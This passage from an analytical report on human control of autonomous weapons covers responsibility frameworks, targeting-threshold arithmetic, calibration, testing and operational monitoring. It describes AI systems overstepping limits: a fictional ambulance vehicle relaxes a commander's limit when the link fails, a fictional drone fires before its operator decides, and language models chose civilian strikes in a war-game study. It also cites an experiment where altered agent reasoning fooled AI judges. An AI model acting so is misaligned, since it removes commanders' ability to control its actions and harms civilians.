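Under these rules, the air base could probably keep its veto mode, but the crew couldn't go to the shelter and leave the system running. The rule for planned targets is stricter than it looks, because the operator has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed since the planning. An operator in the position of Ekelhof's pilot couldn't see through the cloud to confirm this, so somebody else would have to watch the compound. That is a real burden, but the children in the Kabul courtyard are a good reason to accept it.

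The proposal keeps the wider loop. Someone still has to decide beforehand which exception applies and whether a stretch of desert is empty, but the proposal rules out settling everything in advance.

### Does more autonomy mean less for the operator to do?

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the Institute for National Strategic Studies tie the human role to how much the system does by itself. They describe five levels:

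- **Levels 1 and 2.** Software sorts data or ranks options. A person decides, and has to question the output and the assumptions behind it.
- **Level 3.** The system carries out limited tasks while a person oversees it. Annett and Giordano consider passive monitoring insufficient, so they want fixed points for intervention and compulsory reviews.
- **Level 4.** The system selects and carries out actions within a defined mission. People exercise authority through design and authorisation.
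- **Level 5.** The system adapts and directs itself in complex environments. Control then comes from institutions, validation before deployment and limits in doctrine.

The air base doesn't match a single level of this scheme, because in veto mode the software works at Level 4 but the operator has the human role of Level 3. The system's autonomy alone therefore doesn't determine how much the operator has to do.

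Annett and Giordano also want mandatory human checkpoints whenever a situation crosses a defined escalation threshold. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) opposes pausing an automated process for human input, because this slows the AI and gives the person only a narrow set of options. It proposes building the commander's intent into the algorithm from the start. The objection about narrow options is fair, and it applies to the officer at the air base who sees only twenty buildings. But writing intent into software also narrows the options, and the commander must do it before knowing what the situation will be.

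### When nobody answers

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose treating the machine somewhat like a junior officer. The commander states the mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the machine works out how to achieve that purpose. They argue that this matches how many Western armed forces already delegate, and that it works better than constant supervision when communications are jammed.

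Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, which doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it. Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because the vehicle served the commander's wider intent.

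They are probably right about an ambulance. In a weapon, the same behaviour would relax a limit just when the link has failed and nobody can object. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead requires a weapon that can't finish within the intended time and area to break off or ask for more input. Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless present their concept as suitable for all military AI, including weapons. At a minimum, a commander would have to specify which limits the machine may relax and which it may never cross.

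In a fictional case in Trabucco's essay for the Modern War Institute, a drone requests permission to strike a vehicle that it calculates will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone fires with one second left, while the operator is still thinking, and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco says that asking only whether the operator had control is wrong, and she points to the developers and to the planner who authorised strikes in remote areas.

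Her story also shows how much depends on what a system does when the operator doesn't respond. Under individual approval it doesn't strike, but under supervision with a veto it does. Somebody chooses the default long before the attack, and in the story that choice mattered more than anything the operator did.

### Who does what

The proposals above, and the problem of suppliers discussed below, suggest the following division of work.

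| Function | Who performs it | What that person must know | Last moment to change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose training data | Designers | How the data differ from the places and objects the system will meet | Before testing; later changes require retraining and new tests |
| Design the screen and stop controls | Designers | How tired or overloaded people read and react | Before fielding, or at the next tested update |
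| Certify the system for a type of use | Testers and the authority that accepts the system | Its error rate, and people's error rate, in those conditions | Before deployment, and again after each significant change |
| Approve a planned target | Commander, with intelligence staff and lawyers | What the target is, who is nearby and what the law allows | Weapon release, if new information can reach the crew |
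| Set the area, time limit, target types and threshold | Commander | Local conditions and where the system tends to fail | Activation, or later if the link works |
| Decide what silence means | Designers offer the options; the commander chooses | How likely the link is to fail, and the cost of each mistake | Activation, or later if the link works |
| Approve a single engagement | Operator | What the object is and why the system proposes to attack it | Weapon release |
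| Veto a single engagement | Operator | The same, and how much time remains | Weapon release, or shortly before impact if the weapon can be diverted |
| Restrict or stop the whole system | Operator or watch officer | What normal behaviour looks like | Any time while the link works, but too late for weapons that can't be recalled |
| Change the model or its permitted uses | The armed force or its supplier | What differs between versions | Before installation; the armed force may get no say if the supplier runs the model |

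The frameworks broadly agree about design, testing and mission limits. They differ most over the two rows on single engagements:

- Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to choose or approve the target in most cases, and accept a veto only for certain defensive systems.
- Annett and Giordano want compulsory human checkpoints at escalation thresholds, which need not mean every engagement.
- Trabucco wants operators to be able to end an engagement, but doesn't require them to approve it.
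- Hepworth and colleagues let the commander decide when the machine must ask.
- Technology and Society carries the most permissive view, in which Cummings would allow a weapon to act without live control once it has passed strict certification.

The chair of the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons wrote in April 2026 that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed", as JURIST reports. Supporters of any of the five positions could claim that theirs meets that standard.

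### What falls between the jobs

Dividing the work makes it harder to assign responsibility for mistakes, and a better table of who does what can't fix this. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that spreading responsibility across commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers "creates an accountability void", because none of them sufficiently understands or controls the system. Annett and Giordano warn, in part one of their analysis for the Institute for National Strategic Studies, that spreading authority over several groups makes it less clear who caused an outcome. The legal scholar Laurie Blank calls one version of this problem "temporal accountability collapse", according to Responsible Statecraft. A mistake in training the model may come years before the strike, which makes the link between the mistake and a civilian's death hard to see.

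Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of such a system, so somebody is always responsible. They may be right about responsibility, but people in the chain can each do their job and still lack a fact that someone else in the chain has.

Even when the armed forces have divided up the work, information may not reach the person who needs it. This happened in an accident that involved no AI. In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi aircraft. According to Technology and Society, one person on a radar plane had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but a different controller on the same plane, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know. One government investigation found 130 human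 errors that contributed to the shootdown.

The air base has a similar gap. The engineers know that their training recordings include few geese, and the commander knows that there is a lake beside the runway. Neither fact is alarming by itself, and nobody may connect them before geese appear. Dividing the work well therefore requires specifying what each group must tell the next, as well as who decides. Boardman and McNeish's debrief shares some of this information, but only after a mission. The engineers could share it earlier by handing over a short list of known weaknesses with the system, which the commander would check against the site.

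Boardman and McNeish warn that people may control every individual system and still lose control of the combination, because systems that work together can behave in unexpected ways. The person responsible for one system may then be unable to see the fault and have no authority to correct it.

### When a supplier controls the model

Most of these frameworks assume that the armed force has the final say over its own system, which may not be true if the system depends on a commercial AI model. In July 2025, Anthropic announced an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for the Pentagon. By March 2026, the two were openly disputing the company's limits on the use of its models, especially for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) starts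 from this dispute.

Wei and Shu identify five ways a supplier can influence military decisions without command authority. It can build refusals and restrictions into the model. It can change the model in an update. It can withdraw access, and even the possibility of withdrawal gives it bargaining power. It may also know things about the model's behaviour that the user can't inspect. Lastly, military staff may gradually adapt their habits to what the product does well.

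Software updates matter most for parameters set in advance. Suppose the supplier of the air base's classifier installs a new version overnight. The survey drone that used to score 0.74 now scores 0.91. The commander's threshold is still 0.9 and the screen looks the same, but the system will now fire at the drone even on a quiet day. The update has changed the balance of errors that the commander chose, even though nobody on the base changed a setting.

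Weapon makers have long built in limits that users can't change, like the rule that stops the base's gun from firing at anything larger than a small car. But when a supplier runs or updates a model remotely, the limits can change after delivery, so a designer outside the chain of command can adjust them during a war.

To prevent this, Wei and Shu want the state to keep control of six things:

- which outputs may inform which actions
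- which model handles which task
- when a model changes, with the option of going back to an older version
- what the system must refuse or refer upwards
- the records
- the final approval of any action

The state would own the software layer that does this, and commercial models would sit behind it as replaceable parts.

The proposal is sensible in outline, particularly the right to freeze a version, but Wei and Shu haven't tested it. They also withhold their own design's inner workings as trade secrets, which is awkward because their paper asks customers to insist that suppliers provide records they can audit. Replacing a model is also harder than the word "replaceable" suggests. A score of 0.9 may not mean the same thing in two classifiers, even if both use the same 0-to-1 scale. A force that swaps one for the other would have to repeat its tests and choose its thresholds again, possibly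 during a war.

Wei and Shu treat a supplier's restrictions mainly as a loss of state authority. People who distrust a government's plans for autonomous weapons might welcome these restrictions as an extra safeguard. But the company can change its terms or lose the contract, so commanders can't count on the same limits when they plan.

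## How parameter settings fix the balance of errors

A commander who sets a confidence threshold is deciding how many wrong attacks to accept to stop real threats, often without seeing how many wrong attacks to expect or how many threats would be stopped. Engineers can estimate both if they know how well the sensor works and how common real threats are. They can use the same calculation to show how much a person who approves each attack can help.

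### What each setting controls

Armed forces can fix six main kinds of parameter in advance:

- The target class limits what the system may attack. It also affects how easily the classifier can tell targets from everything else.
- The area determines which harmless objects the system will come across.
- The duration limits how far conditions can change after the commander last checked them.
- The number of engagements caps the damage from any one fault.
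- The confidence threshold trades false engagements against missed threats.
- A limit on expected civilian harm protects bystanders, who may die even when the system has identified its target correctly.

The first four appear in *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS). Under the draft, states should also ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript.

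Target class may be the most important parameter. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from those that are military only because of how someone is using them. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be back on its normal route by the time a weapon finds it, while a tank remains a military object. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that existing autonomous weapons mostly attack missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, but warns that these limits are loosening.

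US forces have used limits on civilian harm to decide who must approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike estimated to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the defense secretary or the president, according to leaked documents and testimony cited in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025). The reported figure for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008 was 35. Reports from Gaza also describe numerical limits.

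### The threshold rule

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, gives a rule for choosing the confidence threshold. Suppose a sensor scores every passing van, and a share *p* of the vans (the base rate) is hostile. Before anyone looks at a van's score, the odds that it is hostile are *p* / (1 − *p*).

The score changes those odds. Its likelihood ratio is how common that score is among hostile vans divided by how common it is among harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the original odds multiplied by this ratio.

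Attacking is a mistake if the van is harmless, so its expected cost is the probability that the van is harmless times the cost of a false engagement. Holding fire is a mistake if the van is hostile, so its expected cost is the probability that the van is hostile times the cost of a missed threat. Attacking has the lower expected cost when:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false engagement / cost of a missed threat)

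*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives a general version that measures each type of error by how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one. Only the ratio of these two amounts matters, so nobody has to assign a number to either.

The rule also applies if the air base's scores are true probabilities. Setting a threshold of 0.9 then means treating a false engagement as nine times as bad as a missed threat, because 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. At 0.7, the ratio is about 2.3. The commander may never have thought of the setting as a ratio between the two errors.

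Expected harm to bystanders raises the probability of hostility needed to justify an attack. If attacking a target that isn't hostile is as bad as missing a threat, the system should attack when the probability that the target is hostile exceeds 0.5. If the attack would also do harm to bystanders that is half as bad as a missed threat, the threshold rises to 0.75. If that harm is as bad as a missed threat, no probability is high enough to justify attacking.

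### A thousand vans

Santoro's white van argument contains no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Of 1,000 vans, 20 are hostile. Scores are normally distributed within each group, with an average of 0 for harmless vans and 2 for hostile ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The scores are points on a scale, not probabilities.

A score of *x* then has a likelihood ratio of e^(2*x* − 2). At equal costs, this ratio must exceed 980 / 20 = 49, so the threshold is 2.95. The table shows average results for three cost ratios.

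| Cost of a false engagement compared with a missed threat | Threshold | Hostile vans attacked | Harmless vans attacked | Hostile vans missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.79 | 11.6 | 35.6 | 8.4 |
| Equal | 2.95 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 16.6 |
| Ten times | 4.10 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 19.6 |

If a false engagement and a missed threat are treated as equally bad, the system misses five out of six hostile vans, because harmless vans outnumber them so heavily. If a false engagement is treated as ten times as bad as a missed threat, it attacks about one van in 2,600, and a force that holds those values has little use for the system. If a missed threat is treated as ten times as bad as a false engagement, three quarters of the attacks hit harmless vans. The rule minimises total harm according to the values people put into it, but the result may still be unacceptable.

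The base rate matters just as much. At the threshold of 2.95, about 69 percent of attacks hit hostile vans. If the number of hostile vans falls from 20 to 5 and nobody changes the threshold, that share drops to 35 percent, even though the sensor works as before. The correct threshold would be about 3.65, but the commander may not know that hostile vans have left.

Choosing a better area can achieve more than adjusting the threshold. Suppose intelligence officers identify a road used by 100 of the vans, including 10 of the 20 hostile ones. If both kinds of error count equally, the threshold for that road is 2.10, and the system attacks 4.6 hostile vans and 1.6 harmless ones. It hits more hostile vans than it did across the whole city, and no more harmless ones.

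A better sensor doesn't automatically reduce false engagements. If hostile vans averaged 3 instead of 2, the threshold that treats both errors as equally bad would fall to 2.80, and the system would attack 11.6 hostile vans and 2.5 harmless ones. False engagements would rise because the lower threshold leads the system to attack more vans. A commander who kept the old threshold would get 10.4 correct attacks and 1.6 false ones, the same number of false attacks as before.

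### When approving each attack helps

At equal costs, the system proposes about five attacks per 1,000 vans, of which 3.4 are correct and 1.6 are wrong. Suppose a person must now approve each one. Rejecting a wrong proposal prevents a false engagement, but rejecting a correct one lets a hostile van go. The reviewer therefore improves the result only if:

(share of false proposals rejected / share of true proposals rejected) > (number of true proposals / number of false proposals) × (cost of a missed threat / cost of a false engagement)

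If a false engagement and a lost correct one are equally harmful, the right-hand side is 3.44 / 1.58, or about 2.2, so the reviewer must be at least 2.2 times as likely to reject a false proposal as a true one to avoid doing net harm. A reviewer who rejects half of the false proposals and a quarter of the true ones does slight net harm, because they prevent 0.79 false engagements but lose 0.86 correct ones.

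That standard is harder to meet than it may seem, because the harmless vans among the proposals are the ones that looked most like hostile vehicles in the sensor data. A reviewer who relies on the same cues will probably find them suspicious too.

Some deference to the system is reasonable. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that a reliable alarm raises the probability of a real target, which changes the reviewer's best threshold. In the van example, a proposed target has a 69 percent chance of being hostile, so the reviewer should reject it only if independent evidence favours "harmless" by more than 2.2 to 1. A high approval rate therefore does not by itself prove automation bias.

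Meyer and Kuchar calculated how well a person and a machine can perform together. They measure sensitivity as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average scores of targets and non-targets. The van sensor has a sensitivity of 2, and adding a person with a sensitivity of 1 raises the combined figure to only 2.06. Two detectors with a sensitivity of 1 each gain more, reaching about 1.3 together. These are best cases, in which the person has independent information and gives the machine exactly the right weight. In many experiments they review, people adjusted too little to base rates and the consequences of errors. A person who trusts a much better machine too little can make the results worse than the machine would achieve alone.

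Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply similar mathematics to an autonomous weapon. They measure the operator's influence as the uncertainty that remains about whether the weapon will attack once the machine's classification is known. The operator's share of influence falls below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator. An operator who approved attacks at random would have a very large share, so the share does not measure the quality of the operator's decisions. The model gives the same result for an operator in the loop and one on the loop, but only because it ignores time pressure.

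Approval becomes much more valuable when the parameters are wrong. If only 5 of the 1,000 vans are hostile and the threshold is still 2.95, most proposed strikes are on vans that are not hostile. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, even a reviewer who rejected proposals at random would improve the result. Raising the threshold would work better, but somebody first has to notice that fewer vans are hostile.

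A reviewer who sees only proposed attacks can't recover the 16.6 hostile vans that the system missed. If the designers lowered the threshold to 2, the reviewer would see 10 hostile vans and 22 harmless ones. A reviewer who rejected 95 percent of the harmless vans and 20 percent of the hostile ones would leave 8 correct attacks and 1.1 false ones. That is better than the system alone, but the reviewer would have to make 32 decisions instead of five. If they rejected only 80 percent of the harmless vans, false engagements would rise to 4.5.

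Designers can also calculate when to refer a case to someone else. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) does this for robots by comparing the penalty for a mistake with the penalty for a referral. At low ratios the robot should act on every prediction, and at 20 to 1 it should refer many of them. The formula gives each referral a fixed penalty and leaves out mistakes by whoever receives it, which are the main point in dispute for weapons.

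### Scores that match real frequencies

The rule works only if engineers know how often predictions with a given score are correct. Statisticians call a classifier calibrated when its scores match those frequencies, which is different from a commander's calibration of the settings. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detectors, explains that predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct about 80 percent of the time.

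Neural networks often fail this test. Their last step usually converts raw outputs into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. These numbers are not guaranteed to match real frequencies, even though they look like probabilities. In an example from *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), the scores were too close to 0 and 1, and a correction curve made them less extreme.

A correction can become outdated when the base rate changes. Suppose half the objects in the air base's training recordings were hostile, but only one in ten around the base is. The odds implied by every score are nine times too high. An object that scores 0.9 is hostile only half the time, and the survey drone's 0.74 should have been 0.24. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) studies how to estimate the new base rate, which engineers can use to correct the scores. The method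 assumes that hostile and harmless objects each look the same as they did in training, so it would fail if the enemy bought a new type of drone.

Bad weather or a faulty camera can make the classifier less accurate. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested a neural network that predicts safety from camera images. On normal images, it ranked a random pair of cases correctly 94 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. This fell to 77 percent on blurred images and 68 percent on dark ones. The network's confidence scores barely distinguished altered images from normal ones, so an operator watching them would have had little warning of the drop.

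Engineers can sometimes correct a detector's confidence scores without restoring its lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study of road scenes in fog, where recalibration made the scores more reliable but the detector still located objects less well. The paper also notes that thresholds tuned once on familiar data can't guarantee a particular miss rate in new conditions.

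If fog lowers the average score of hostile vans from 2 to 1, the old threshold of 2.95 yields 0.5 correct attacks and 1.6 false ones. If the scores were properly recalibrated, the system would almost never fire. That is the right response if a false attack is as bad as missing a hostile van, but it would leave the commander without a working weapon.

### What testing can establish

Testers can measure error rates in conditions they have chosen, but measuring rare errors takes many trials. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3 / *n*. At the equal-cost threshold, the van system attacks about 1.6 of every 1,000 harmless vans. To confirm a rate that low, testers would need about 1,900 harmless vans in a row without a false engagement. At the ten-to-one threshold, they would need more than 140,000.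 The strictest settings are therefore the hardest to verify by testing. Calculating their error rates instead requires assuming that real scores follow a bell curve far out in the tail.

Simulation makes large numbers of trials cheaper. Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) built a test for autonomous systems in *REBAR*, a project funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. They tried it on a simulated drone that searched for targets such as mobile radars, using 215 generated scenarios that varied in approach direction, concealment, and the number and positions of civilians.

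The testers score cautiously on purpose, giving a successful run only as much credit as its easiest condition warrants. A drone that finds a vehicle in thick fog at midday gets little credit, since the light was ideal. But the testers still have to decide what counts as success. In one example, the drone passes if it detects an object in half of the camera frames with a confidence of at least 0.35.

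The drone classified objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets near civilians when it should have refrained, even in easy scenarios. A test that measured only mission success would have missed this failure. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be. They acknowledge that simulation can't establish whether a physical kill switch works or how well the hardware resists enemy tampering.

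### Language models without a stated threshold

A language model that recommends targets may have no setting for the balance of errors. Drinkall tested three such models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, in a simulated air war. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on five military, five civilian and five "dual-use" targets, such as railway stations and power facilities. Each model ran 30 simulations, split equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

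Drinkall counted civilian and dual-use strikes and assigned each type an expected number of deaths based on three historical cases. These estimates gave two more measures: the average expected deaths per strike and the worst single strike in each simulation.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
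| LLaMA-3.1 | about two thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The number of civilian strikes differed by a statistically significant amount only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and none of the differences in dual-use strikes were significant. Across all three models, the average expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

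Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The results support this for the three models tested, at least for strikes on civilian targets, but developers have since replaced all three. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and no human players took the same test. The test also identified each target, so mistaken identity doesn't explain the strikes on hospitals. The benchmark therefore measures which harms a model will accept, and a force would also need to test how the model handles uncertainty about what a target is, as in the van calculation.

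### Who should choose the cost ratio

If the balance is a matter of policy, as Santoro argues in his Modern War Institute essay, operators shouldn't choose it, but that leaves open who should. The threshold rule suggests how to divide the work, because it separates facts from values. Engineers can measure the likelihood ratios, and intelligence staff can estimate the base rate. Neither has special authority over the cost ratio, which political and military leaders should set.

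When the air base's commander lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, a reviewer can't tell from the threshold alone whether the commander expects more hostile drones or has become more willing to risk false engagements. If the scores already account for an increase in hostile drones, only the second explanation makes sense. Staff could record the expected share of hostile drones separately from the relative weight given to false engagements and missed threats. They could also show the commander how many of each type of error to expect before the commander confirms the setting.

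Leaders would also need to set different ratios for different kinds of mistakes, because shooting a goose wastes ammunition, shooting the survey drone wastes money, and shooting down a light aircraft kills people.

Operators may not share the leaders' values. Douer and Meyer modelled a machine three times as sensitive as its operator. When the operator and machine weighed errors similarly, the operator had less than 10 percent of the influence. When their decision criteria differed more than tenfold, the operator's share rose to between 40 and 50 percent. Frequent overrides may therefore mean that the operator rejects the leaders' policy, even if the machine has identified the targets correctly.

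*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) instead describes a weapon that runs simulated scenarios, derives its own weights for protecting its forces and for proportionality, and then decides whether to fire. The machine would then set the weights, which are the only part of the rule that isn't a matter of fact. This also appears to conflict with the UN draft's limit on systems changing their own mission parameters, if the weights count as parameters.

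### The objection that lives have no price

Some critics reject the whole calculation on grounds of human dignity. Drinkall summarises two forms of this argument. The first is that nobody may reduce people to objects of calculation. The second is that decisions about people's fundamental rights must come from accountable human deliberation. The second form is compatible with the threshold rule if accountable people choose the ratio, although critics may reasonably doubt that choosing a general setting counts as deliberating about a particular person.

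A common reply to the first form is that every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a false engagement and that of a missed threat, even if nobody states it. Suppose a commander refuses to compare lives and instead allows one false engagement per 1,000 vans. The threshold becomes 3.08, and the system behaves as if a false engagement were 1.3 times as bad as a missed threat. Stating the ratio at least lets other people object to it.

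That reply shows that a threshold has consequences, but not that it is permissible to trade one person's life against another's. A critic can accept the arithmetic and still conclude that nobody should build the weapon. The ICRC, for example, proposes a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, however high the score. It would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. A white van is military only because of how someone uses it, so under that rule an autonomous weapon could not attack one at any threshold.

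## How systemic failure can be detected during operations

A threshold may stop giving the intended balance of errors when conditions change, so somebody has to notice the change. Santoro's Modern War Institute essay gives that job to operators, but it doesn't say how large a departure from the expected pattern should worry them or who may switch the weapon off.

### What a monitor can measure

Ordinary software often crashes or displays an error when it fails, but machine-learning software can keep running normally while its answers get worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) calls this a silent failure. The watch officer at the invented air base therefore needs evidence about the system's decisions as well as its equipment.

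| What she tracks | How fast it reacts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed errors | Hours to months, because someone must find out what the weapon hit | Errors at places nobody inspects; threats that passed without doing visible harm |
| Engagement rate | Minutes to days | Faults that leave the total unchanged, such as shooting geese and ignoring drones |
| Distribution of confidence scores | Minutes to days | Mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence |
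| Changes in sensor input | Seconds to hours, sometimes before any shot | Objects that look the same as before but now mean something different |
| Operators' rejections | As soon as an operator reviews a proposal | Errors that the operator also fails to recognise or never sees |

Confirmed errors are the only direct measure of what the commander cares about, but they are also the last evidence to become available. At the base, a patrol can collect the wreckage the next morning, but after an air strike on a distant building, it may take weeks to find out what happened. The US military took 19 days to admit that the Kabul strike was a mistake, even though reporters were investigating it.

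The faster measures can change for harmless reasons. More engagements may mean a fault or just a bigger attack. *WATCH* (2025) describes a medical example in which a standard monitor may raise an alarm because a hospital's patients have become slightly younger, even though this shift is benign. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing in two stages. Staff first test whether the inputs, the outputs or the relationship between them has changed. If so, they test whether performance has fallen. For a weapon, the second stage again means waiting for confirmed errors.

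A high approval rate can reflect either a reliable system or routine approval, so *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording each rejection and the reason for it. A watch officer would learn much more from five rejections in an hour that all give geese as the reason than from an approval rate of 97 percent.

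### Kinds of systemic failure

Drift starts after a system enters service. Autumn light may change how every object looks on camera, or fewer hostile drones may arrive, which makes the old threshold wrong. Drift is hardest to spot when the enemy buys the same quadcopter that local hobbyists fly, because the sensor data look the same as before but the quadcopter may now be hostile. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert, and warns that operators may be unable to detect drift in systems that advise commanders.

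Errors in shared training data may be there from the first day, so a monitor that compares this week with last week won't find them, because they are part of its baseline. Small Wars Journal warns that a misclassification inside a model could travel across sensor networks and command chains before anyone could stop it, and Richard and colleagues note that fleets built on one or two underlying models can fail together. Staff could look for such faults by comparing the system with a classifier trained on different data, or by pooling records from several bases. Pooling helps because an anomaly that could be chance at one base probably isn't if it also appears at four others.

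Deception is harder to detect because the enemy chooses what the monitor sees. Good decoys produce high scores and a normal engagement rate, so the operation appears successful until someone examines the wreckage. An enemy may also fool an AI model that checks other AI. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the false-positive rates of AI judges by up to 90 percent.

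An interface fault can cause harm even when people notice that something is wrong. The Military Times opinion piece *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that often halted with a vague error message. Operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator repeatedly restarted the machine and unknowingly gave a patient several overdoses. Counting restarts would have revealed the habit, which measuring the machine's inputs would have missed.

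A single catastrophic error may have a systemic cause, but it produces no pattern in advance.

### Control charts and sequential tests

A control chart plots a measurement over time and marks limits around its usual value. Suppose the base's system labels 16 objects hostile on an average day, and the detections are independent. The daily count then has a standard deviation of 4, the square root of 16. A Shewhart chart, the standard kind, sets its limits three standard deviations from the average, so any day with more than 28 hostile labels raises an alarm. For measurements that follow a bell curve, SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives an average of one false alarm per 370 points, or about one a year for a daily chart.

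If the average suddenly doubles to 32 labels a day, the watch officer will usually get an alarm within a day or two. If it creeps up from 16 to 20, the alarm will take about 29 days on average, because most daily counts will still fall below the limit. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* explains that a Shewhart chart uses only the latest point, while a cumulative-sum chart also uses earlier ones. She could keep a running sum of each day's count minus 18, reset it to zero whenever it turns negative, and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. At an average of 20 labels a day, the sum would grow by about two a day and trigger the alarm in about ten days.

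Staff can test whether the rate of confirmed errors has risen. In a fixed-sample test, they decide in advance how many engagements to assess and draw a conclusion after assessing them all. In Abraham Wald's sequential test, they check after every engagement whether the evidence is already strong enough to draw a conclusion. The test is part of a theory that *Sequential Analysis* traces to the testing of military equipment in the Second World War. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that when one of the two error rates being compared is the true one, no other test with the same probabilities of a wrong conclusion needs fewer observations on average.

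### Detecting a doubled error rate

Suppose testers found that 5 percent of engagements were false, and staff want to know whether the rate has risen to 10 percent. They accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of catching the rise, which statisticians call 80 percent power. For a fixed-sample test, the usual approximation is:

number assessed = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / 0.05]² ≈ 149

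The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the chosen false-alarm rate and power. An exact calculation, which accounts for errors coming in whole numbers, gives 169 engagements and an alarm at 14 or more errors. An estimate of 150 engagements is close enough for planning.

Wald's test keeps a running score. A false engagement is twice as likely at the 10 percent rate as at the 5 percent rate, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the score. A correct engagement has a probability of 0.90 at the higher rate and 0.95 at the lower, so it subtracts 0.054. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches ln(0.80 / 0.05) = 2.77 and clears the system when the score falls to ln(0.20 / 0.95) = −1.56. Starting from zero, four false engagements in a row would raise the alarm, and 29 correct ones in a row would clear the system.

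If the rate really has doubled, the average score gain per engagement is 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054, or about 0.0207. Dividing the average final score by this gain gives the average length of the test:

(0.80 × 2.77 − 0.20 × 1.56) / 0.0207 ≈ 92

The same method gives about 80 if the rate is still 5 percent. Both figures are slightly low because a score usually overshoots the limit.

The test takes longer to resolve a rate between the two, averaging about 115 observations at 7.2 percent. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* warns that for such rates the sequential test can need more observations than a fixed-size test. Here its average stays below 150, although a single run may need more.

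Staff would also have to repeat the test, because a system that passes today may fail next month. Allowing for tests that miss the rise, an alarm takes an average of about 115 assessed engagements with Wald's method and 190 with the fixed one. If nothing is wrong, repeating Wald's test produces about one false alarm per 1,600 assessed engagements.

### Slow and fast campaigns

If analysts assess only one strike in five, the fixed test takes about 750 strikes to collect 150 results. At the doubled error rate, about 75 of those strikes are false engagements, and about half of these would have happened at the old rate too. Wald's test takes about 460 strikes, including 46 false engagements.

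Time matters as well. The following figures assume that each assessment takes a week, and that the system keeps attacking in the meantime.

| Strikes per day | Test | Days until the result | False engagements by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fixed | 382 | 76 |
| 2 | Wald's | 237 | 47 |
| 500 | Fixed | 8.5 | 425 |
| 500 | Wald's | 7.9 | 396 |

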